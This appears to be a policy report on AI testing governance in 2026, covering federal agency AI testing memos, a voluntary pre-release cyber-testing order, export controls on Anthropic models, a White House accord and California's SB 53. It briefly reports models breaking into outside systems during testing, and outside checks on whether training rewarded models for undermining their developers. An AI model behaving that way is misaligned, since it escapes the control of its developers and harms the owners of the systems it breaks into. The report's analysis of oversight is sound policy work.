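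In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit California's transparency law and the European code of practice. According to OpenAI, this framework depends on the compute thresholds in the law, while the Preparedness Framework does not and may go further than the law requires. Legal duties therefore changed what OpenAI wrote down. They may also have made it riskier for the company to ignore its own test results, but OpenAI does not connect any particular test or release decision to them.

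On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models from inside the company. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, but will now have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers, and Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

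OpenAI presented these agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the voluntary September 2026 accord with the White House. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this is plausible but stresses that nobody was forcing the company to act. He also points to another origin, a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 12 September to match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The November agreements give outsiders less access than that, which suggests that OpenAI promised more in response to a rival than it delivered under the accord.

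## How did federal agencies test the AI they use themselves?

The 2023 order led to a testing requirement for federal agencies, though it never required AI companies to run tests. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how agencies operate, told them to test AI that could affect people's safety or rights, and to stop using any that did not meet its requirements. The Trump administration replaced these rules in April 2025 but kept most of the testing requirements. Agencies have completed many assessments since 2024, but they have also missed deadlines and moved tools out of the category that requires testing. There is little public evidence that a required test led an agency to change or drop a tool.

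Most of these tests have little in common with CAISI's tests of frontier models. CAISI tests, for example, whether a model could help someone build a weapon, while an agency that buys software to help doctors read breast exams needs to know how often the software misses a cancer.

### The duties of March 2024

OMB issued the rules as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo known as M-24-10. It covered AI whose output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action affecting safety or rights. It also listed purposes for which agencies had to presume AI was covered.

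Suppose an agency wanted a tool that recommends whether to approve disability claims. It would first write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, its expected benefit (ideally measurable, such as shorter waiting times), who might be harmed, and whether the data suited the task. It would then test the tool in conditions as close as possible to real use. If the vendor kept the model secret, the agency could send the model sample claims and check the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. Next, an office not directly involved in developing the tool would review the assessment and the test results. This "independent evaluation" did not have to include a second test.

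Once the tool was in use, the agency had to monitor it and repeat the realistic test at least once a year. Because the tool affects people's rights, the agency also had to check whether it worked significantly worse for some demographic groups. The agency had to consult the people affected, notify those who received an adverse decision, and, where feasible, let them appeal to a human or opt out of the AI.

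Agencies had to do all this by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI. OMB could grant an extension of up to a year. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a requirement, but only after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The memo did not cover national security systems, and it exempted intelligence agencies from its testing duties.

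### What the 2025 memo kept

The replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), merged the two categories into one called "high-impact AI". This category covers AI with significant effects on areas such as civil rights, health, safety, critical infrastructure, and access to jobs, housing or government services.

| | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
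|---|---|---|
| Test before use | in conditions that mirror real use | must reflect "expected real-world outcomes" |
| Impact assessment | required | required, with a cost analysis and a signature from whoever accepts the risk |
| Independent review | a separate step | part of the impact assessment |
| Performance across demographic groups | required test for AI affecting rights | no separate test; the assessment covers data on protected groups and plans against unlawful discrimination, where relevant |
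| Monitoring | ongoing, with a new test at least yearly | ongoing, with testing and periodic review "where feasible" |
| Notice of adverse decisions, and opting out | required for AI affecting rights, with exceptions | not among the minimum practices |
| Pilot projects | no general exemption | exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Deciding that a presumed use is not covered | chief AI officer, after a risk assessment, with a report to OMB within 30 days | an "appropriate" official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing; OMB sees it on request |
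| Waivers | chief AI officer | chief AI officer, on the same grounds |
| Extensions | up to one year, from OMB | none mentioned |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

M-25-21 also requires agencies to train staff who use the AI, provide human oversight, offer a route to appeal, and give users and the public a way to submit feedback. The most important test it no longer requires is the one for differences between demographic groups. The change in who can decide that a tool is not covered attracted less attention, but it matters because tools that are not covered need none of these tests.

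The duty to test survived the revocation of the 2023 order partly because Congress had required OMB, in the AI in Government Act of 2020, to issue guidance of this kind. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, only allowed officials to demand reports from companies. The duty may have lapsed briefly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, dates the end of M-24-10 to January 2025 in a timeline in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), but OMB wrote in April 2025 that M-25-21 was rescinding the older memo.

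### Nine in ten tools needed more time

Agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. By 16 December 2024 they had listed 227 uses that affected safety or rights, and 206 of these (91%) had received extensions, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. Agencies most often asked for more time to do independent evaluations, reduce newly discovered risks, and complete impact assessments. In reviewing the requests, OMB considered whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical services.

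A tool that lacked even one required practice needed an extension, so the extensions do not mean that nine in ten tools had gone untested. In *AI in Action*, Clare Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%.

These counts of completed documents do not show how many tools failed a test or how many an agency changed afterwards. There is also no earlier figure to compare them with. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the 2022 inventories of 15 of 20 agencies, so nobody knows how many of these tools agencies would have assessed without the memo.

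A tool with a full extension would have had to comply by December 2025. M-25-21 gave it another four months.

### A shrinking share of covered uses

Late submissions raised the 2024 total to 2,133 AI uses at 41 agencies, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The 2025 total was more than 3,600. Covered uses rose from 351 in the 2024 inventory to 445 in the 2025 inventory, but their share of all uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

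NASA accounted for part of the fall. It listed 425 uses, mostly research, up from 18 the year before, and only one was high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been about 14%.

Reclassification also contributed. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by name across the two years. Of those first classified as affecting safety or rights, 175 were later labeled high-impact and 32 were not, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight uses that had not been classified that way were later labeled high-impact. For more than half of the 32 downgrades, agencies explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

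This test differs less from the older one than Brookings suggests. Brookings describes it as a Trump administration change from a test that covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, but under M-24-10 agencies already had to ask whether the output was "a principal basis". Some agencies were also reading that phrase narrowly before 2025. Just Security described a border surveillance system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles. The Department of Homeland Security decided that the system did not affect rights, because an officer reviews its output before acting. M-25-21 gives little support to that reasoning, since a tool can count as high-impact with or without human oversight.

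The Department of Health and Human Services listed nearly 450 AI uses in 2025 and classified two as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* One tool that is no longer classified as high-impact extracts information about parents from notices about children separated from them at the border. The department argued that the tool only pulls out data points and checks that the forms are complete. That description is fair, but officials use the output to follow up on missing information about separated families, so an error could matter a great deal.

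Federal agencies together placed 110 uses in a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all. The government has since moved further from that approach. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact rules, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026).

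### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

More than 85% of the high-impact tools in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards, Brookings found. After the deadline of 3 April 2026, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives the results, including these:

| Agency | What it had done |
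|---|---|
| Labor | reported full compliance; its one high-impact tool removes personal information from documents |
| Veterans Affairs | filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact tools in use; retired or moved back to pre-deployment four others |
| NASA | reported compliance, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | retired one pilot; listed no appeal process for its other two high-impact tools |
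| Environmental Protection Agency | reclassified a records system as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for the one high-impact tool in use |
| Energy | reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | did not reply or post an updated inventory |

The four tools at Veterans Affairs are the best sign in this list that the deadline affected what agencies used. According to Government Executive (2026), the department had 215 of the 445 high-impact tools in the 2025 inventory, more than any other. It changed the status of these four around the time it had to comply or stop using them, but the account includes no test result that might explain the change.

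Agencies used very few waivers. The Energy Department had one for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review, although the department did not class the tool as high-impact and so did not need a waiver. Agencies had easier options than a waiver, which requires a risk assessment, a written finding by the chief AI officer and a report to OMB within 30 days. Reclassifying a tool requires only a written explanation, and calling it a pilot requires only a certification.

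Agencies risked little by missing the deadline. OMB wrote in M-25-21 that the memo creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by an untested tool would struggle to sue over a missed requirement. Enforcement depends largely on OMB, auditors and Congress.

### From classification to retirement at Homeland Security

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, began using a tool called Hurricane Score in February 2019. The tool gave a score from one to five to noncitizens living in the community while their cases proceeded. A higher score meant the person was more likely to try to disappear.

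The department classified Hurricane Score as affecting rights and listed it as deployed in its 2024 inventory, reproduced in ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). Under M-24-10, ICE therefore had to test the tool in realistic conditions and compare its performance across demographic groups by December 2024 or the end of any extension. Under M-25-21, the tool became high-impact, and ICE had until 3 April 2026 to document the required practices or stop using it. The department had posted an inventory in January but did not update it until July, when it listed the tool as retired.

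ICE stopped using a risky tool when it reached a deadline, which appears to be what the memo intended, but it is unclear whether a test influenced the decision. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports neither a test result nor an official reason. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as the agency had intended. ICE may equally have wanted to avoid the paperwork, or no longer needed the scores.

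Other entries in the July update are better evidence of how an agency can avoid the requirements. ICE moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to "pilot" ten months after it went into operation, and deleted the fields on its safeguards, which were all marked "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had already entered.

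ICE also put a face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, into use before finishing its checks. Officers use the app to photograph people and look for a match in government databases. A copy of the app's inventory entry on DHS AI Explorer lists its first day of operation as 20 May 2025 and its pre-deployment testing and impact assessment as "in-progress". ICE had not evaluated the underlying models itself, because another agency owned them. M-25-21 required an impact assessment before deployment but gave agencies until April 2026 to document their compliance, so it is arguable whether ICE had broken the rules at that point. After the deadline, the app was still in use and DHS had not published an update.

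### What auditors found

Inventories depend on what agencies choose to enter, so audits are a better check. In September 2026 the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reported on five high-impact tools that help the IRS select its cases. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), two of the five had no documented impact assessment five months after the deadline. The IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21. Only one of the five had records of data-quality tests.

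IRS staff told the auditors that they had checked the data for all five tools and found it fit for use. This may well be true, since a missing form doesn't prove that a test was skipped. Completed forms wouldn't prove that the checks were good either, but without records, nobody else can repeat the checks or find out what they covered. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November.

The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact AI uses by the April deadline. That September, its inspector general told it to classify such uses better, according to Bracken (2026) in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

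The Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory of individual AI uses, and its guidance on responsible AI, which includes monitoring systems after deployment, is not binding. GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects for a report in October 2026. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the department had also filled only three of ten authorised positions in the office that helps teach staff about the guidance.

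Staff shortages affect civilian agencies too. An Agriculture Department official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Human oversight is one of the practices M-25-21 requires for high-impact tools.

Buying AI from a vendor makes testing harder. GAO studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies, and officials at all four had trouble deciding how to test a system before and after signing a contract. NIST officials told the auditors that no universal tests exist because AI services vary so much. To save time, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a tool for drafting disaster plans, then found that the contract did not let it require further testing from the vendor.

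### Tests that did change a decision

In the clearest case in GAO's report, Veterans Affairs tried out SoKat, a system that read veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking so that staff could alert crisis responders. The department dropped SoKat in January 2023, fourteen months before M-24-10, the earlier of the two memos, without putting it into full use. Officials had concluded that it did not improve on their existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

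Cost and performance also motivated the other good examples. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, runs the same tests on several leading chatbots to see whether new versions are worth their higher prices. Officials on Maven, a military project that identifies possible targets in images, gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their systems before making larger purchases.

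Testing can also reveal a problem without affecting an agency's decisions. FEMA staff found that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images did poorly at distinguishing between types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and FEMA renewed its use of the vendor for another year. It had retired the model by February 2026, for reasons GAO does not give. Veterans Affairs also kept no record of what it had learned from SoKat, although it had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

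## What has the federal return to model testing in 2026 changed?

President Trump's 2026 order set up voluntary federal testing of models before release, but the government's two biggest known interventions that year did not depend on it. In June the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, which led the company to take them offline, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Both actions changed who could use a model and when. There is much less evidence that the return to testing has changed the tests themselves, partly because the government keeps its standard secret. In September six companies promised to bring in outside auditors, and the first deadlines fall on 31 December.

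### Why the administration returned to testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The announcement alarmed officials and helped persuade an administration that had tried to minimise AI regulation to back some safety measures, according to the NPR report *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Prairie Public, 2026).

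CAISI kept testing models after the 2023 order was revoked, but in 2026 the White House and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect classified networks, took charge of part of the testing.

The administration disagreed internally about how far to go. Trump cancelled a signing planned for May because he worried that the order would make US companies lose their lead over China. That draft gave officials up to 90 days with a model, and the final order cut this to 30. The 90-day review was already voluntary in the leaked text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, although Steptoe, a law firm, describes it as mandatory. Tom's Hardware mentions an earlier draft that would have made testing mandatory. If that is right, officials had dropped the requirement before the public saw any text.

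Leading companies cooperated with federal testing partly to avoid harsher measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

### What the June order set up

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or assist hacking, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies had the same 60 days to create a framework through which developers could volunteer their models.

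A developer would first ask the government whether its promising new model was covered. The director of the NSA would decide, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. If it was, the developer could give officials access to the model for up to 30 days. The developer would then release it to "trusted partners" chosen with the government's help. These might be power companies or banks, which could use the model to find and fix their own security weaknesses before attackers got hold of the model.

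The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to the partners, though many press accounts describe them as the period before public release. If partners then had the model for two weeks, officials could have received it 44 days before the public did. The order sets no minimum, so a company that gave officials three days would still comply.

The new order's threshold depends on a model's ability, whereas the 2023 order relied mainly on training computation. Ability is a better measure of danger, since the threshold would cover a small model that hacks well and exempt a huge one that hacks badly. But someone has to test a model to know whether it meets the threshold, and developers can't determine this alone because the threshold is secret. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.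 CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. This is true in that the agency must build and run the benchmark whether or not companies cooperate. But nothing in the order lets the NSA demand an unreleased model, so it would presumably have to wait until an unwilling company released its model.

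The order expressly rules out using section 3 to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This exclusion is narrower than it sounds because a later clause preserves every power agencies already have under other laws, including export controls.

### What the August framework settled

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. It briefed invited companies the next day but did not publish the text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Most of what is known about the contents comes from unnamed people who heard about the briefings, chiefly through Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

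By these accounts, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". Officials from several agencies review each model. Companies should submit a version as close as possible to the one they plan to release. This avoids the problem ARC had with GPT-4, when it tested only earlier versions, but leaves companies less time to fix whatever the testers find.

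During the review, the models stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. Nolan takes these to be the developer's own employees. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of a powerful model before anyone outside has checked it, which most testing rules ignore. But the reported wording is unclear about whose employees are meant, and the limits could just be a precaution against leaks by government staff.

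The voluntary scheme for US developers excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. It was never likely to reach Chinese companies, as the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), and CAISI can still test their models after release. The exclusion is harder to defend for American open models, because their release can't be undone. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

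The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was unclear who the trusted partners would be or whether they could include foreign governments.

### The two orders compared

| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | binding duty to report | voluntary; section 3 cannot be used to create licensing |
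| Trigger | training computation above 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for mainly biological models), or a very large computing cluster | cyber ability above a classified threshold, as judged by the NSA director |
| Risks covered | biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence through tools, self-replication | cyberattacks |
| Access | test results and other information, but not the model | the model itself, for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
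| Publication | thresholds public, companies' reports confidential | benchmark and threshold classified, no duty to publish results |

Under the 2026 order, officials can run their own tests, so they can learn more from companies that cooperate than they could under the 2023 order, but they learn nothing from companies that refuse. The 2023 order applied to unwilling companies too, but let them decide what to test. Neither order required developers to run tests or allowed officials to block a release because of a bad result.

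The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps in the voluntary approach: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The secrecy makes all three hard for outsiders to check.

### Which models the government saw, and what followed

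Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out in June, within days of the order. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had extra filters against dangerous requests. According to Quartz (2026), the US government, UK AISI and other outside testers red-teamed them for thousands of hours before the launch. Anthropic said none of the testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request.

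On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, Anthropic announced that the government had told it by letter to cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. An official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5*. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which DW (2026) put at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the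 model’s return*.

This is the strongest evidence from 2026 that the federal government can force a change in a release, but it does little to show that federal testing is valuable, because the models had already been tested. The government cited national security, but the public accounts do not connect its directive to any test result. The case also showed other developers that submitting a model for testing did not protect them from having to withdraw it later.

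Within two weeks, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI started with 20 partners, and Quartz (2026) reported that its chief executive told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited release began.

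OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), and no law appears to have compelled it. But the government had just shown what it could do to a rival, whose models were still restricted when OpenAI agreed.

Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and no delay was reported (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

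All of these cases came before the August framework, so they can't show whether it works. Nolan reports that the companies at the August briefing agreed to the framework. Those named as present include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but there is no public list of the models they have submitted since. People in the industry told Semafor, in *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, that companies that were not briefed may stay out simply because they know too little about the terms.

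OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Path to Astra* announced that a group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities first, and that wider access for defenders would follow. These testers resemble the order's trusted partners, but OpenAI presented the arrangement as one of its own safeguards. The later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was also OpenAI's own.

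### US testers first, British testers second

In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* repeated its account. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before its partners received the models.

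The official called this the policy for every new frontier model. But UK AISI had tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their launches. Both can be true if US agencies tested each model first, but no public timetable shows that they did.

UK AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's newest model at the time. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. The company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a fuller retelling of the Politico story. The White House's request to Anthropic probably contributed to UK AISI's lack of access, though Anthropic did not say so.

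The loss of even one model matters because recent system cards feature UK AISI's findings more prominently than those of its American counterparts. Outsiders therefore lost a likely source of independent results on Mythos 5.1, and any NSA results are classified.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In December UK AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network (The Straits Times, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, 2026). It had tested both without the usual safeguards against misuse, so OpenAI was evidently still giving it more access than ordinary customers get. That doesn't show whether UK AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, or whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its Mythos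 models.

### The case for voluntary testing, and the secret standard

The best argument for the voluntary approach is that it has produced more access than the binding one did. The 2023 order required companies to send in paperwork. By May 2026, five companies were letting CAISI test their models, and no court could strike that arrangement down for exceeding the Defense Production Act. Officials can also change what they test without writing a new rule, which is useful when models' abilities advance within months. The administration argues mainly on economic grounds that binding rules would slow US companies and help China.

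Companies have reasons to take part. Steptoe suggests that companies with vetted models may face less regulatory scrutiny or sell to the government more quickly. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the choice of trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic is an obvious example, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the scheme "de facto licensing". OpenAI, by contrast, called for mandatory pre-release testing by CAISI on the day of the order. In *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*,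 The Decoder attributed this position partly to safety concerns and partly to self-interest, since large companies can bear the cost more easily than small ones.

The most specific criticism concerns the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed a kind of attack, a dangerous model could escape review, and if it was too sensitive, a company could be delayed a month unnecessarily. The article proposes that government-funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as assessors, because they already do classified work and take no money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. The article also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted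 partners.

Others want to take the job away from the intelligence agencies altogether. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI oversight, told Nolan that the job belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because it stops developers from tuning models to the test and attackers from taking ideas from it. Those reasons apply much less to the definition of a covered model or the terms on which companies hand one over. The order does not classify the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", and that the administration was talking to many more companies than the three that had seen the draft. The official's reply gave no reason for the secrecy. On the NSA's double role, the order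 requires the director to consult other officials, but they all work for the same president and none can overrule the decision.

### The September accord and its deadlines

Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had broken into outside systems during testing. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

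The accord has four layers of control, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, which appear in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | Promise in September | Date set in December |
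|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking into systems | announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | assess independently whether the controls work | hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
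| Independent board committee | oversee the controls and receive reports from the other layers | "aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

None of these dates had arrived by early December, so nearly everything in the table was still a promise. OpenAI had made the most public progress, reaching agreements with four outside assessors in November. It also says a safety committee of its foundation's board may oversee decisions on whether a model is ready for the next stage. It is unclear whether that committee is independent enough, because the accord doesn't define independence.

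The third layer could change evaluation most, but it requires less than it may seem to. An auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intends, which might involve attacking a model or might mean reading logs and interviewing staff. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so different companies' audits may be impossible to compare. The accord also gives officials no access to models. Unlike the White House commitments of July 2023, the four layers include no promise to publish anything.

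Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord says its measures might one day become law. On 9 October the president's new AI task force went a little further and said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, though the Straits Times account mentions no law or penalty to enforce this. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It was created on 4 October, so its report is due at the beginning of February 2027, just after the last of the companies' deadlines.

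## What have state and city testing laws changed?

California's SB 53, the first US state law of its kind on frontier models, has changed what large developers write down, but there is little evidence that it has changed how they test. Since 1 January 2026 it has required them to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, but it lets them choose the tests. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York City's law on hiring software, enforced since 2023, instead requires independent audits that use a prescribed calculation. Researchers later examined 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit.

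### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 2023 order used the same threshold, but the bill expressly counts operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the testing duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

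The law deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A company could therefore comply without testing for bias or political persuasion.

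| Document | Who must produce it | Contents | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | large developers | thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, use of outside evaluators, security of model weights, risks from internal use | public; reviewed yearly; material changes published with a justification within 30 days |
| Transparency report | all frontier developers | intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved | public, by the time a new or substantially modified model is released |
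| Internal-use summary | large developers | any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Incident report | all frontier developers | the date, a short description, and why the incident qualifies | to the same office within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

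A system card can serve as the transparency report. The internal-use summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised yearly report on incidents. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report dangers or violations.

Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply to large developers and reach $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just big enough to count as large, though a company could commit several violations.

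SB 53's deadline for transparency reports addresses a problem from 2025, when Google excused its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release a preview. The law makes no exception for previews, because the duty applies once a company makes a new model available for others to use. A delay like Google's would now break the law if the model was above the compute threshold. A company also couldn't avoid the duty by describing a model as "not a frontier model", as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, because the duty depends on how much computation went into the model, which outsiders often don't know.

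### A binding promise, but no prescribed test

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess dangerous capabilities and to "comply with" that description, but it doesn't specify any tests. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside biologists will spend two weeks testing every new model. If it skips this step, the attorney general can seek a penalty. A rival that promises only "appropriate expert review" could probably comply by having one biologist spend an afternoon with the model. The law thus makes some voluntary promises legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

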